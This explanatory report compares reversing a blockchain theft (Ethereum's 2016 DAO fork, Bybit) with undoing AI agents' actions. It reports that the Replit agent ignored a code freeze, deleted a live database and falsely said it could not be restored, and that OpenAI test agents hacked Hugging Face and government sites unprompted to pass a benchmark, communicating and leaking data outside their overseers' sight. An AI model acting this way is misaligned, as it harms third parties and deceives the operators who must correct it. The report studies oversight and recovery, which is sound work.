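The LME could cancel a day of nickel trades because it ran the market and its members had agreed to its rules. Ethereum, a network for digital payments and automated contracts, has no operator with that power. Its users still took back about $53 million of stolen currency in 2016, but they could not reverse a theft almost thirty times as large in 2025.

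### How a blockchain works

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. In 2016, computers called miners grouped Ethereum's new transactions into blocks and added them to the record, while the other computers rejected any block that broke the network's rules. Each block contains a code calculated from the previous block, so anyone changing an old transaction would have to replace every later block too. This lets strangers pay each other without a bank. It also means that a payment stands even if it results from a theft, because no controlling authority could return the money, as Fortune (2016) explained. Shares settle a day after a trade, but a payment on Ethereum normally settles as soon as it enters the record.

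A hard fork is a change to the network's rules that is incompatible with older software. Everyone who accepts the change has to install new software. If some people refuse, the blockchain splits into two chains that share a history up to the fork and grow separately afterwards.

### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. Its investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to finance. By 25 May 2016 it had raised about $150 million, around 14 percent of all ether in existence, according to *Revisiting “The DAO”*, a history published by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The fund's philosophy was "code is law", meaning that the program would replace managers.

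Investors who disagreed with the others could split off their share into a new "child" fund. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a mistake in the way the program did this. To split off a stake of 100 ether, for example, the program moved the ether and then let the investor's own software run, when it should first have reduced the stake to zero. The attacker's software used that moment to request another split. The stake still stood at 100, so the program moved another 100 ether, and the cycle repeated. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, which Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by computer scientists, valued at about $53 million.

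### What the waiting period made possible

The stolen ether was now in a child fund, and nobody could withdraw ether from any new child fund for at least 27 days. SiliconANGLE (2016) described the wait as a precaution against rapid withdrawals.

On the first day of the wait, some people on the network flooded Ethereum with transactions to slow the attacker, which was a crude kind of halt. Four days later, a group of volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether, about 8.1 million, into child funds they controlled.

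Developers first planned to freeze the stolen 3.6 million ether. On the day of the theft, Ethereum's creator described a proposed soft fork, a tightening of the rules that remains compatible with older software, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016). Miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds, and no past transaction would change. On 28 June, researchers found that attackers could use the new rule to overload the network, and developers dropped the plan. They still had time to prepare another because the thief could not withdraw the ether for at least 17 more days.

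If the thief could have moved the ether on 17 June, the soft fork would have come too late even without the flaw.

### The vote and the fork

The second plan was a hard fork that would move the ether to where investors could collect it. According to Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, no single body could make this decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the network. The foundation instead held an online vote among ether holders to choose the default setting in its software. Users could override the default, but those with no opinion would probably leave it alone.

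Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* put support at 87 percent at the last update. That figure does not measure turnout. Holders also had little time, since Wilcke published the specification on 15 July and the fork took place on 20 July.

That was 33 days after the theft. The 27-day wait was over, but this only allowed the thief to start the withdrawal process. Futurism gave 21 July as the deadline, so the developers had about a day to spare.

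At block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether from the thief's and the volunteers' funds into a recovery contract, a program that paid investors one ether for every 100 DAO tokens they returned. Roughly 85 percent of miners followed the new rules, and investors had already collected about 4.5 million ether when Buterin (2016) announced the result in *Hard Fork Completed*. By November 2017, they had collected 97 percent of what The DAO owed them.

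The fork changed the balances of certain accounts and left other transactions alone, which DL News describes as an "irregular state change". Someone who had sold a bicycle for 20 ether on 1 July, for example, kept the ether. The developers could limit the change to those accounts because the thief had not yet paid the stolen ether to anyone. Fortune called the fork a full rollback, but a full rollback would have returned the whole network to an earlier state.

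On the day of the theft, Buterin had also advised programmers to avoid putting more than about $10 million into most contracts until they had better tools. Like a limit on order size, this would reduce the harm from a mistake that nobody had found.

### The people who kept the old chain

Some miners and users refused the fork and continued the old blockchain under the name Ethereum Classic. Its supporters said in a declaration of independence that they wanted a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference". Buterin (2016) told users in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same number of coins on both chains.

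The thief lost the ether but kept about 3.6 million Ethereum Classic coins. An exchange began trading Ethereum Classic three days after the fork, and the coin's price reached a third of ether's. On 6 September the thief moved the 3.6 million coins out of the child fund. In November 2017 BitMEX valued the thief's remaining coins at roughly $60 million, more than the stolen ether had been worth on the day of the theft.

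Without a central operator, a complete reversal needs almost everyone's consent. About 85 percent of miners supported the 2016 reversal, and it was still incomplete. A US share exchange can void a trade for both sides at once, but on Ethereum each computer's owner chooses which rules to follow, so the majority could not make the minority accept the reversal. Enough traders wanted the minority's coins to give the thief a fortune.

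### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency, including 401,347 ether, from the exchange Bybit. Bybit required at least three people to approve a transfer from the wallet that was robbed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the attackers changed what the approvers saw on their screens, so the approvers authorised the theft without realising it.

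Arthur Hayes, a BitMEX co-founder who owned a large amount of ether, wrote that day that he would support another reversal, arguing that the community had "already voted no on immutability in 2016", Benzinga reported. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* said that no serious person in the Ethereum community was proposing one. Tim Beiko, one of Ethereum's main developers, called the idea "technically intractable", Sherwood News reported.

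The main difference from 2016 was that no waiting period applied, so the thieves could move the Bybit ether immediately. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) said that North Korean hackers had already converted some of the assets to bitcoin and other currencies and spread them over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The 2016 fork took 33 days to agree and carry out. A fork also could not have recovered bitcoin that the thieves had bought, because it could change only Ethereum's record.

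The Bybit thieves took about 0.33 percent of all ether, compared with about 5 percent in the 2016 theft, according to an investor quoted by Benzinga. Fewer holders therefore had a direct interest in recovering the stolen ether.

### How a theft draws in innocent people

Suppose a thief steals 100 ether worth $200,000 and the price stays the same.

| Time after the theft | Transaction | Who has the stolen ether |
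|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | | Thief 100 |
| 1 hour | Anna buys 100 ether from the thief for $200,000 in bitcoin | Anna 100 |
| 2 hours | Ben buys 40 ether from Anna for $80,000 in digital dollars on Ethereum | Anna 60, Ben 40 |
| 3 hours | Ben pays a builder 10 ether for finished work | Anna 60, Ben 30, builder 10 |

If the theft is reversed within the first hour, only the thief loses money. After three hours, the network could take the 100 ether from whoever holds it now and return it to the victim, or it could undo every Ethereum transaction since the theft.

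| | Take the ether from its holders | Undo every transaction on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Loses $120,000 | Loses $200,000 |
| Ben | Loses $60,000 | Gets $20,000 of building work for nothing |
| Builder | Loses $20,000 | Loses $20,000 |
| Thief | Keeps $200,000 in bitcoin | Keeps $200,000 in bitcoin |

Either way, the victim recovers everything and other people bear the loss. Anna is like a trader who buys shares and resells them before the exchange cancels her purchase. Undoing everything would also reverse payments between people who had never dealt with the thief, and sellers who had already shipped their goods would lose the money.

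Real cases are harder, since a thief can split the ether among many buyers or mix it with other people's. An Ethereum account shows only a total balance, so if Ben already had 40 ether of his own, nobody could tell whether he paid the builder with stolen ether or his own.

In April 2026, a thief took at least $293 million from a service called Kelp and used some of the stolen tokens to borrow other currencies on Aave, a lending platform. This left Aave with bad debts, although nobody had attacked it directly. In the same month, a fault in Litecoin, another digital currency, produced a chain of 13 invalid blocks before miners replaced it with a valid one. By then, outside services had exchanged other assets for coins that the correction erased, according to CryptoPotato's *Here's How Litecoin (LTC) Contained a Massive MWEB Exploit*. Miners had to replace the blocks because they broke Litecoin's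 rules, but reversing even 13 blocks harmed people who had relied on them.

### Freezes where someone has control

Some digital assets do have an operator. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The largest issuers can freeze their tokens at any address.

They used this power on 30 October 2026, when attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, breaking the record set by the Bybit theft. Tether froze about $1.6 billion and Circle more than $800 million (Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026)). The frozen total soon reached roughly $3 billion, and Binance promised to cover all losses from an insurance fund and its own money (The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026)). The attackers still held large amounts of ether and bitcoin,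 which have no issuer to freeze them (Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026)).

A network can also give emergency powers to a small group. Some of the money stolen from Kelp was on Arbitrum, a separate network linked to Ethereum. Three days after the theft, nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's security council voted to move 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, into a frozen wallet (Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026)). That was about a quarter of what the thief had taken. One council member, Griff Green, had volunteered in the rescue of ether from The DAO ten years earlier.

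The council needed only nine votes, whereas the 2016 fork needed thousands of people to install new software. Critics asked how a network could be called decentralised if a committee could freeze anyone's money. They were right that the committee had this power, and the freeze worked because Arbitrum had something close to an operator for a few days.

### Does one reversal undermine every payment?

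Opponents of the 2016 fork believe a payment is useful only if it is final. A shop that ships goods in return for ether has to trust that a majority will not later vote to take the ether back. Once the network has helped one victim, others can ask for the same treatment, and experts told Sherwood News that nobody could apply a fair standard for deciding which thefts deserve a reversal.

The circumstances of 2016 strengthen this objection. Investors in The DAO owned about a seventh of all ether, and the people appointed to settle the fund's disputes included Buterin and others from the foundation. In an open letter published the day after the theft, someone claiming to be the attacker said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code (Fortune (2016)). Most people would call it theft, but the fund had promised to let code decide, which weakened its grounds for complaint.

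Defenders of the fork reply that finality has always depended on people. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* describes what Buterin calls the "social layer", the participants who decide what the network is for. They choose which software to run, so they can change the record if enough of them agree. On this view, a payment is final because such agreement is extremely rare.

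The years since 2016 support that reply, though less strongly than its defenders suggest. Blockworks points out that Ethereum did not intervene when thieves stole $620 million from the Ronin network in 2022, or after another large theft in 2023. Those thieves may have moved the money too quickly for a fork to help, so the cases are weak evidence of restraint.

A fault in 2017 is better evidence. It permanently locked about $180 million in wallets made by the company Parity, and some of the money belonged to one of Ethereum's founders. Nobody could spend the locked ether, so releasing it would not have taken anything from an innocent buyer. Users also did not have to act before a thief could move it. They still did not agree to a fork, and the owners never got their money back.

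## The Replit deletion of 2025: what an AI agent's operator can undo

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a customer's live database on Replit, a service that builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions. The customer recovered the data, even though the agent had told him he couldn't. A company that lets an AI agent work on its own database can restore an earlier copy without anyone else's consent, whereas reversing the theft from The DAO took 33 days because thousands of people had to agree to change a shared record.

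### A code freeze with nothing to enforce it

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent and declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

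The freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent kept its access to the database. SaaStr says Replit's design gave users no way to enforce a freeze. Nothing enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit either. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, so a destructive command during development deleted real records. Lemkin had not realised that the database was shared.

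Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it acted.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier state, could not restore a database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quoted what appears to be Replit's documentation, saying that a rollback also reversed database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

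If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could have restored with one click. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. An operator deciding how to recover therefore needs information from a source other than the agent that caused the damage.

Recovery was also simpler than cancelling a trade. No counterparty had bought or resold anything, so nobody had to give up a gain, and Lemkin could start the rollback himself.

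Other AI agents have failed too. A few days later, Vanlightly, a software blogger, came across a case in which Gemini CLI deleted a user's files. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, cites a study that found 547 confirmed safety failures by coding agents in 16,586 issue reports. The study rated 326 of the failures high or critical.

### What Replit changed

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollback, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the database separation began as a beta release.

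Replit's *Development and production* describes the current design, in which the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. This protects the data even if the agent ignores an instruction and nobody is watching.

The agent can still affect the live data in one way. If it deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app deletes that column from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves without reading can still lose data.

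Replit also delays permanent deletion. If a user removes a live database, the app loses access to it immediately, but Replit's support staff can still recover it within seven days. Like The DAO's 27-day wait, the delay leaves time for someone to notice a mistake.

### Snapshots, logs and transactions

Lemkin's recovery relied on a snapshot, a copy of a system's state at one moment. Replit's agent saves the project's files, its conversation and the database in a snapshot at each milestone, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. Restoring a snapshot removes all changes made after it. If the last snapshot was taken at 9:00 and an agent deletes the customer list at 9:40, the restored database lacks the orders placed in those 40 minutes.

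A log that lists every change in order can fill that gap. The database can start from the 9:00 copy and repeat the logged changes up to 9:39. Databases that can return to any chosen minute generally work this way. Replit's *Production Databases* describes this kind of restore for live data. Users carry out the restore separately from a rollback of the app.

By default, Replit's rollback now restores the app's files to an earlier state but not the database. This keeps recent customer records, but it can pair old software with newer data. Knight's return to its old code failed because of a similar mismatch.

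A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either all together or not at all. A program can withdraw the changes until it commits the transaction, which makes them final, much as a trader can withdraw an order before it is matched. This helps only if the agent's tools leave the transaction open long enough for someone to check it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that lets agents update a database and found that it committed each update before reporting back, so no open transaction remained when they tried to roll back the update.

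### Undoing a task step by step

A snapshot of a company's computers does not include a customer's inbox or bank account. For tasks that involve several organisations, programmers use the saga pattern, in which each step has a compensating step that offsets it. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating steps for those already completed, usually in reverse order. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) credits the idea to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem.

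For example, a travel program books a flight and then a hotel but cannot find a rental car, so it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller no longer has useless bookings, but she may have paid two cancellation fees, so the program has compensated for its actions without restoring the earlier state.

The program must also know which steps it finished. If a payment succeeds but the record of it disappears, the program may charge the customer again when it restarts, according to AI Engineer, which organises a conference for software developers. Programmers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the payment company recognises a repeated request and ignores it.

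### An edit, a refund and an email

A hypothetical agent that handles complaints for a subscription service confuses two customers called Maria Silva. At 2:00 p.m. it changes the wrong Maria's account from "active" to "cancelled", refunds her $120, and emails her that her subscription has ended. An employee notices the mistake at 2:30.

| Action | What the company can do at 2:30 | Result |
|---|---|---|
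| Account edit | Write the saved value, "active", back into the record | Restored |
| $120 refund | Ask Maria to return the money or agree to a new charge | Compensated |
| Email with a mistaken notice | Send a correction | Compensated |
| Email that also contains the other Maria's address | Apologise and ask her to delete it | Neither |

Even the account edit cannot be fully undone, because restoring the record does not give Maria back the half hour when she could not use the service.

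Researchers disagree about how to classify sent emails. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. The better label depends on the content. A correction can repair most of the harm from a mistaken notice, but if the email disclosed another customer's address, the recipient will still know it.

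Restoring the company's whole system to 1:59 p.m. would erase the database's record of the refund, although the money had already left. An agent that resumed from that copy could find the complaint still open and refund another $120. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence, which addresses this by recording irreversible effects and restricting what an agent can retry after a restoration.

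If the agent edits the account first and sends the email last, it can compare the customer number in the complaint with the one on the account before it sends any money. If the numbers don't match, only the edit has to be reversed.

### A formal limit on undoing

Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". They studied users who change their minds while an agent is working, but the same limits apply when someone discovers a mistake. They put each action into one of four classes, and each class determines what it costs to undo the action:

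- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, do not change the outside world, so there is nothing to undo.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, and the only cost is carrying it out.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, so some cost is unavoidable.
- Irreversible actions have no affordable compensation. If one conflicts with what the user now wants, the agent cannot fully satisfy the user.

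This result follows directly from the definitions, as they acknowledge in their proof. It still applies to a more capable model once that model has acted. The model can only choose different actions or a different order, and its developers can give it tools with better ways to undo mistakes. The difficult part is classifying real actions correctly.

They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

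ρ = tools whose actions are idempotent or reversible ÷ all tools available

Suppose the complaints agent has four tools, which look up an account, edit it, pay a refund and send an email. Under their classification, the first two count towards the ratio, so ρ = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

Zhai and colleagues also claim that a run of n actions should include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with an unavoidable cost. For 20 actions and a ratio ρ of 0.5, that is at least ten. But this assumes that the agent uses its tools about equally often. If it looks up accounts 17 times, makes one edit, pays one refund and sends one email, only two of its 20 actions have an unavoidable cost. The ratio describes the tools an agent has, so to predict the cost, an operator also needs to know how often the agent uses each one.

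Their rule for deciding how far to go back is more useful. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction and returns to just before it. Suppose an agent planning a conference has finished 12 steps, including booking a hotel in Lisbon at step 5, and the organiser then moves the conference to Porto. The agent keeps the first four steps, undoes or compensates for the rest, and continues from there. Going back further would discard good work, while going back only to step 8 would leave the Lisbon booking in place.

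In 1,008 runs with the DeepSeek-V3 language model, this rule produced results about as good as starting again and wasted roughly a fifteenth as many completed steps. The tools were simulated and each was labelled with its class, so the runs do not test what happens when a label is wrong or a real cancellation fails.

### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi tried to label 536 real tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Their registry has five classes, each with a suggested policy.

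| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can return | 31 | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
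| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | 115 | Never act without approval |

A tool belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or person responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Lemkin's case clearly met the first two conditions.

The registry rates 115 of the 203 tools that change something, or 57 percent, as irreversible. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible could be different, because a tool's basic rating reflects the broadest effect it can have. A tool that can run any database command gets a high rating even if people mostly use it for small edits. The count also treats all tools equally, however often agents use them.

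The labels are drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance. Sufi, one of the two co-authors, reviewed 150 of them and gave ratings for 148. Only 75 of his ratings (50.7 percent) matched the registry. His ratings were not independent either, because for 139 of the tools he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed.

The 50.7 percent match understates agreement across the registry, because the sample included every tool in the two smallest classes. Weighting each class by its size would raise the match to about 74 percent. But Sufi rated 67 tools higher than the registry did and only six lower. He agreed with 30 of the 34 irreversible labels he checked, but with only one of the 31 restorable labels. The registry is therefore least reliable for tools that make changes and that its policy would let an agent use without asking.

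The protocol has its own, simpler labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive". They don't show whether an action can be compensated for, so a payment that the company can refund gets the same label as one that it cannot. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with their own for 481 tools and found differences for 118. In 20 cases, an agent following the protocol's labels could act without approval where the registry would require it.

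### When restoring a file erases a colleague's work

Restoring even a perfect copy of the earlier state can delete later work that should be kept. Suppose an agent changes a price in the first paragraph of a contract at 10:00. A colleague adds a delivery date in the third paragraph at 10:20, and at 10:30 someone notices that the price is wrong. Restoring the copy from before 10:00 corrects the price but also deletes the delivery date.

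Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files and three ways of undoing an agent's edit.

| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Restores it | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Restores it | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
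| Merge the versions | Restores it | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same in all four versions of the file. Merging compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. If the later edit is on the same line as the agent's, the program cannot determine which words to keep, so a person has to decide.

A similar test with a database shows why a check can miss the damage. An agent created a table, and another user then added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that user's row, but it returned the database to exactly the state it had been in before the agent acted, so a comparison with the old state would show no damage.

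The undo command in Git, a program that records successive versions of software, went back one version. A colleague had since saved a newer version, so the command removed that version from the main line of work and left the agent's in place.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the software around it. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, so labelling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would be wrong for at least one of these browsers.

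These tests show that an agent's operator can lose work this way even when the undo command works as designed. They do not show how often this happens, because they were small and staged, and each change finished before the next began. Replit's rollback also removes all changes made after the chosen point. A user can recover them by rolling forward, but only until someone changes the restored version.

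### Undo is rare in agent research

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any way to roll something back.

Even that count combines systems that may do different things: correct a fact in the agent's memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the last ability is rarer still. Their count covers research papers, not products, so it does not show how many companies offer a rollback like Replit's.

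Correcting an agent's memory may not be enough to undo its mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly records that a customer has closed her account, and then refuses three of her requests. After correcting the record, the company still has to reverse the refusals, and it can find them only if the agent noted which stored fact led to each decision. Ding and colleagues argue that agents should keep such a note with every action. They also point out that two well-known tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

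Some newer systems have a built-in undo function. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* describes a rule that works as a rollback mechanism in STRATUS, a 2025 agent system for cloud services. DAPLab's *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University, describes two open-source programs that save an agent's whole computing environment and quickly restore it. An agent repairing a website could try one fix, go back, and try another. This suits experiments inside the saved environment, but it cannot take back an email the agent sent during the first attempt.

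### The cost of asking first

If an operator cannot undo an action, the obvious precaution is to require a person's approval first. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often this would interrupt an agent by replaying records of 2,158 runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent did ordinary tasks in 1,209 of the runs, and in the rest an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agent read.

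They compared several rules for when the agent must ask. Their own rule uses the five classes. To prevent leaks, it also requires an agent that has read data to ask before using any tool that could send information to an unapproved destination.

| Rule | Approval requests in ordinary runs | Attackers' actions that would need approval | Successful ordinary runs with no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 | 312 of 770 |
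| Ask according to whether an action reads or writes | 1,895 | 18 of 29 | 118 of 770 |
| Five classes with the leak guard | 1,904 | 29 of 29 | 119 of 770 |

The five classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. About 85 percent of the successful ordinary runs would have paused at least once. At one minute each, 1,904 approvals would take almost 32 hours.

The rule caught all 29 attacks, but it caught 11 of them only because it treated web visits as possible leaks. Without that treatment, it caught 18, the same number as the simpler rule. Of the 47 attacks that had succeeded, these 29 were the only ones the researchers could link to a particular action.

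Nobody answered these requests, so the replay does not show whether people would have refused the ones they should have. Citigroup's trader overrode warnings in 2022 without reading them all. An employee who has approved hundreds of harmless refunds may likewise approve one to the wrong customer without reading the request.

Saving a copy before each change could make some approvals unnecessary, but it hardly helped in the replay. Only 15 of the 59 file changes the researchers considered met the conditions for an automatic copy, and 14 of those were in the runs with hidden instructions. In ordinary runs, approval requests fell from 1,904 to 1,903.

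A budget may save more time when a company can compensate for an agent's actions. For example, it could let an agent pay refunds of up to $50 each and $500 a day without asking for approval. The company can then lose at most $500 a day from the agent's mistakes, though an honest customer with a $60 claim has to wait.

A company can delay actions that nobody can undo, which gives it time to cancel them, much like the gap between trade and settlement. If the complaints agent's emails are held for an hour, the employee who notices the mistake at 2:30 can delete the message to Maria before it is sent. A 15-minute hold would have ended by then. A hold is also useless if nobody checks for errors while it lasts, and some messages cannot wait. A customer locked out of her account needs a password-reset email within minutes, and a delayed warning about a suspicious payment may arrive too late to stop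 it.

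## The Hugging Face attack of 2026: stopping AI agents, and proposals for circuit breakers

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The Replit agent had damaged only the data of its own customer, who could restore it himself. OpenAI's agents did their damage on another company's computers, and OpenAI did not find out for a week.

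OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards in its public products so that they would not limit the models. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They were looking for ways to pass the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the records at OpenAI's request and counted about 700 agents taking part, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

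### From the first alerts to the shutdown

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in a test, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds a break-in on one of its internal services and takes the service offline |
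| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and starts to contain them |
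| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own servers before OpenAI knew about it. An alert about a separate break-in, into OpenAI's own systems, led OpenAI to its agents. Without that break-in, OpenAI might have learned even later that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, although Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence and could have used it to trace the attack.

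OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, a team there saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack, and staff traced it to the test but decided not to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". As at Citigroup in 2022, the alerts worked, but the people who received them did not stop the activity.

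### What could be stopped, repaired and recalled

| What the agents did | What the companies could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running | Shut down the tests and the model | Stopped |
| Took control of servers | Rebuild the servers | Restored |
| Copied passwords and digital keys | Replace them | Old copies stop working |
| Downloaded private code and data | Delete the copies they could find | Disclosure remains |
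| Posted private data publicly | Delete the post | Other people may have copies |

OpenAI could not stop the agents all at once. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff shut down six programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every job that used a model from the research model's family, but it found another version six days later. A model is a set of files that can run in many places at once, so the operator has to find every copy. By contrast, an exchange that uses a kill switch on a trading firm already has a list of the firm's open orders.

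Most of the technical damage could be repaired. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, closed the security holes, and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. When OpenAI called on 20 July about passwords it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Replacing a password stops anyone from using the old one again, but it cannot reverse what the agents already did with it.

Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 events to decide what needed repair. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Like a market-wide halt, the filters shut out people who had nothing to do with the failure. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

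An incomplete repair can let an attack resume. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left from the earlier break-in at OpenAI and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the first agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed what they left.

Neither company could take back the leaked information. The agents downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code, and one agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. They also passed results through public websites. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test and a similar one. So the disclosure probably did little harm, but that was because of what the agents were looking for.

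Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered a popular model. Such tampering would have made the repair much harder, because every user who downloaded the model before Hugging Face noticed would have had a bad copy. Similarly, a trader may resell shares before an exchange cancels her purchase.

Hugging Face had to repair its own systems, although it had not caused the attack, and it advised its users to replace their access keys. State officials have since begun to ask whether OpenAI broke the law. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, according to Axios.

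### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. The company responsible learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September. So at least a month passed before the company could respond, and at least two months before the government could.

Even an immediate response could not have reversed a disclosure. Suppose an agent reads a patient's record, and the portal's operator cuts the agent off one minute later. The agent cannot read any more records, but the operator cannot make the first one private again. The operator can replace an exposed account number, but not a diagnosis. It can offer the patient compensation only after it learns what happened. If that takes months, she will not know to watch for fraud in the meantime.

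Access does not always lead to this kind of harm. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two other incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. They also took public information from the SEC's website and posted it elsewhere without being asked. The SEC said they had accessed nothing confidential, so there was no secret to recover.

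### Two pauses in training

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then allowed jobs to resume one at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these measures to the attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

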